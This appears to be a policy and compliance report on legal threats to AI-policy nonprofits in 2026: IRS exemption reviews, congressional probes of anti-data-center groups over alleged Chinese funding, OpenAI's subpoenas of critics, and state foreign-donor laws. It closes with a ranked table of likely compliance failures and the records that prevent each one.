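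On August 27, 2026, the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were reviewing the tax exemptions of the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center, the Council on American-Islamic Relations, and other left-leaning groups that the paper described as "anticorporate" or aligned with labor. Members of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's inner circle were reportedly preparing a "blueprint" for revocations and wanted to finish much of the work before the midterms.

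Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock responded on September 2 with a letter to Bessent and the IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They asked for the blueprint, the names of the officials behind it, and the criteria for choosing groups. They also objected that the 2025 memorandum connects terrorism with political opinions. Their examples include "anti-capitalism" and views on migration and gender, but not opinions about AI.

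The senators relied mainly on Section 7217 of the tax code, which makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members to ask the IRS, even indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

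Section 7217 protects nonprofits less than it may seem to:

- It covers requests about a "particular taxpayer," so an order to look into everyone who finances political violence may fall outside it.
- It doesn't apply to members of Congress, who may ask the IRS to examine any group they like.
- It lets the Treasury secretary make a written request that follows from a change in tax policy. The senators asked whether Bessent had relied on this exception.
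- The Justice Department would have to bring the prosecution, and it answers to the president.

Bisignano has denied that politics affects the agency's work. He told the Senate Finance Committee earlier in 2026 that the IRS had "never" acted on the president's statements about his opponents. If the IRS revoked a group's exemption because of its views, the group could argue in court that the revocation violated the First Amendment, but it would have to survive without most of its grants until the court ruled.

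### Data centers and alleged Chinese money

House Republicans have brought the scrutiny of nonprofits closer to AI policy. Representatives Jason Smith and John Moolenaar asked the Treasury and the IRS to examine tax-exempt groups with ties to the Chinese Communist Party, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations* (April 8, 2026). Nomani and Mizell (2026) report in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* that the two made a further request on September 23, about opposition to AI data centers.

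According to ICNL, the September letter accused nonprofits of "peddling disinformation campaigns" against data center construction. It cited reports by OpenAI and the Bitcoin Policy Institute, and named the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which it linked to Neville Roy Singham, a Shanghai-based businessman. In NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*, Smith said he believes China is paying for protests because it wants to win the race for computing power, and that taxpayers shouldn't subsidize groups that "jeopardize our national and economic security."

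Other Republicans have turned to the Justice Department. Sen. Tom Cotton of Arkansas asked for an investigation of foreign efforts to manipulate opinion on data centers (Office of Sen. Tom Cotton, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026). Six House members went further in a July letter, asking whether groups that lobby or campaign on "AI infrastructure or export controls" should register as foreign agents (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026).

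Chinese influence campaigns may well exist, but that wouldn't show that they account for much of the opposition to data centers. Collins (2026) reported in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* that Republicans lead 55 percent of that opposition. The accusation of Chinese influence would also be awkward to make against Public First Action, which wants stricter export controls on AI chips, since those controls are aimed largely at China.

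### Has anyone named an AI safety group?

These letters and the New York Post report identified no AI safety group for tax action. ICNL's tracker describes dozens of congressional inquiries into nonprofits between November 2025 and early November 2026, but names no AI safety group.

The Trump administration opposes new AI regulation partly because it fears losing ground to China. Officials have also publicly attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and has ties to many people in AI safety. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and a senior Pentagon official calling its ideology "dangerous." In the same month, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*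 (Crozier, 2026) examined who funds organizations that warn about AI. Officials and reporters are already asking who funds these groups, though none of this amounts to a tax investigation.

The closest thing to an official accusation concerned a different law. In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Cruz objected that GovAI had lobbied federal officials, submitted comments on AI policy and co-hosted a conference in San Francisco without registering as a foreign agent. GovAI told Coulter, a reporter, that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required. No charge appears to have followed.

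Anyone can complain to the IRS about an exempt group. In April 2026, a conservative organization asked the agency to review the antiwar group Code Pink, alleging campaign work, excessive lobbying and support for Chinese interests (O'Neil, 2026, *Code Pink Should Lose Tax-Exempt Status for 3 Key Reasons*). An opponent could send a similar letter about an AI charity and attach a screenshot of one careless post.

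As of early December 2026, no complaint to the IRS, the FEC or a state agency about an AI safety group's election work appears to have become public. The best-known complaint in the fight over AI is the one Campaign Legal Center filed against two of Leading the Future's super PACs. The lack of public complaints is only moderately reassuring, because the IRS doesn't disclose the complaints it receives and the FEC keeps its cases confidential until it closes them. The public usually learns of a pending complaint only if whoever filed it announces it.

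### State laws on foreign money

Several states have added their own rules for nonprofits with foreign donors, on top of the federal ban on foreign money in elections. Steptoe describes three:

| State | Whose money | What the law restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | People, companies, governments and parties from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria, or Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro | Groups registered to raise charitable gifts in Florida may not ask for or accept anything of value from these sources. They risk fines of up to $10,000 and the loss of their fundraising license. |
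| Arkansas | People, governments and parties from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | A group that received anything of value from these sources in the past five years must register with the state if it does political work. |
| Connecticut | "Foreign owners" | A 501(c)(4) that got at least 20 percent of its income from them in its latest tax year may not spend money on candidates or ballot measures. |

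The Florida law covers gifts for any purpose, including research. An AI charity registered to raise money in Florida must refuse a $50 online gift from someone in Beijing, even if the charity's office is in California. A small group that accepts online gifts from anywhere could break this law without noticing.

The Arkansas law doesn't forbid such gifts, but it defines political work broadly enough to include influencing a state agency. For example, a group that accepted $500 from a donor in China in 2023 may have to register before asking an Arkansas agency in 2026 to require safety tests for AI models.

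Neither law would affect a gift from Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian. Connecticut's law might, because it isn't limited to hostile countries. A 501(c)(4) that received $300,000 of its $1 million income from a British donor would be over the 20 percent threshold if the donor counts as an owner. Nonprofits don't have owners in the ordinary sense, so such a group would need legal advice before spending money on a Connecticut ballot measure.

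### OpenAI's subpoenas

A private company can also demand to know who funds a nonprofit, because parties to a lawsuit can subpoena documents from outsiders. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had sued to stop OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional for-profit structure. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group.

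Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home in which OpenAI sought his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had been working to pass SB 53, a California bill requiring more openness from developers of the most powerful models. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI asked for information about his group's funding and a list of everyone the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

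Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or other competitors were behind its critics, and that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. That reasonably explains asking Encode about Musk's money, but it is a weak explanation for requesting messages with legislators about a bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticized the subpoenas publicly.

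Calvin said that Encode refused to hand over the documents and that OpenAI didn't pursue the matter. No court appears to have ordered Encode or the Midas Project to comply, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have shown that Musk funded either group. But Johnston said that insurers later refused to cover the Midas Project, and that one of them cited the dispute with OpenAI.

A 501(c)(4) that keeps its donors' names off its public tax return may therefore still have to go to court to keep them private. It can rely on *NAACP v. Alabama*, the 1958 decision that protected the NAACP's membership list, but it will need a lawyer to make the argument.

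### The likeliest failures

No agency publishes figures on the ways small AI groups break these rules, so the ranking below is a judgment. It lists the most likely mistakes first, based on how often a grant-funded group's ordinary work gives it the chance to make each one.

| | Failure | Record that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff don't record time spent on lobbying or on an affiliate's work | Weekly timesheets with a separate code for each kind of work |
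| 2 | The group spends a restricted gift on something the donor excluded | A ledger that lists each gift's terms and matches every expense to the money that paid for it |
| 3 | A 501(c)(4) affiliate pays its share of joint costs late or only in part | A signed cost-sharing agreement, monthly invoices and proof of payment |
| 4 | An employee supports a candidate in the charity's newsletter or on its social media | A written election policy and a log of who approved each item that mentions a candidate, and why it ran that day |
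| 5 | The charity miscounts its grassroots lobbying, or never made the 501(h) election | A copy of Form 5768 with proof of filing, and a file of every message about a bill with its cost |
| 6 | One funder's share grows until the charity fails the public support test | A five-year calculation, updated before the charity accepts each large grant |
| 7 | A 501(c)(4) uses money from a foreign donor or federal contractor in an election | Signed donor declarations and a separate bank account for money it may use in elections |

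Timesheets come first because the problem recurs every week. Ten employees spending five minutes a week on them would use about 43 hours a year in total. Reconstructing a year's work in December would take longer and produce much weaker evidence.

Restricted gifts cause trouble when a group keeps all its money in one account and remembers the terms only roughly. This problem is unusually large for Public First Action because Anthropic's gifts to it are restricted. If anyone challenges its transfers to super PACs, its best defense would be a ledger showing which donors' money paid for them. Steptoe similarly advises groups with federal grants to keep that money separate from the money they spend on lobbying.

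Supporting a candidate is probably less common than bad bookkeeping, but it is the most dangerous mistake for a charity because the ban has no minimum amount. The approval log matters most when a statement is lawful but looks bad. Suppose a charity criticizes a congressman's position on an AI bill three weeks before his primary. A log entry made that morning, noting that his committee would vote on the bill two days later, is much better evidence than an explanation the director writes after a complaint.
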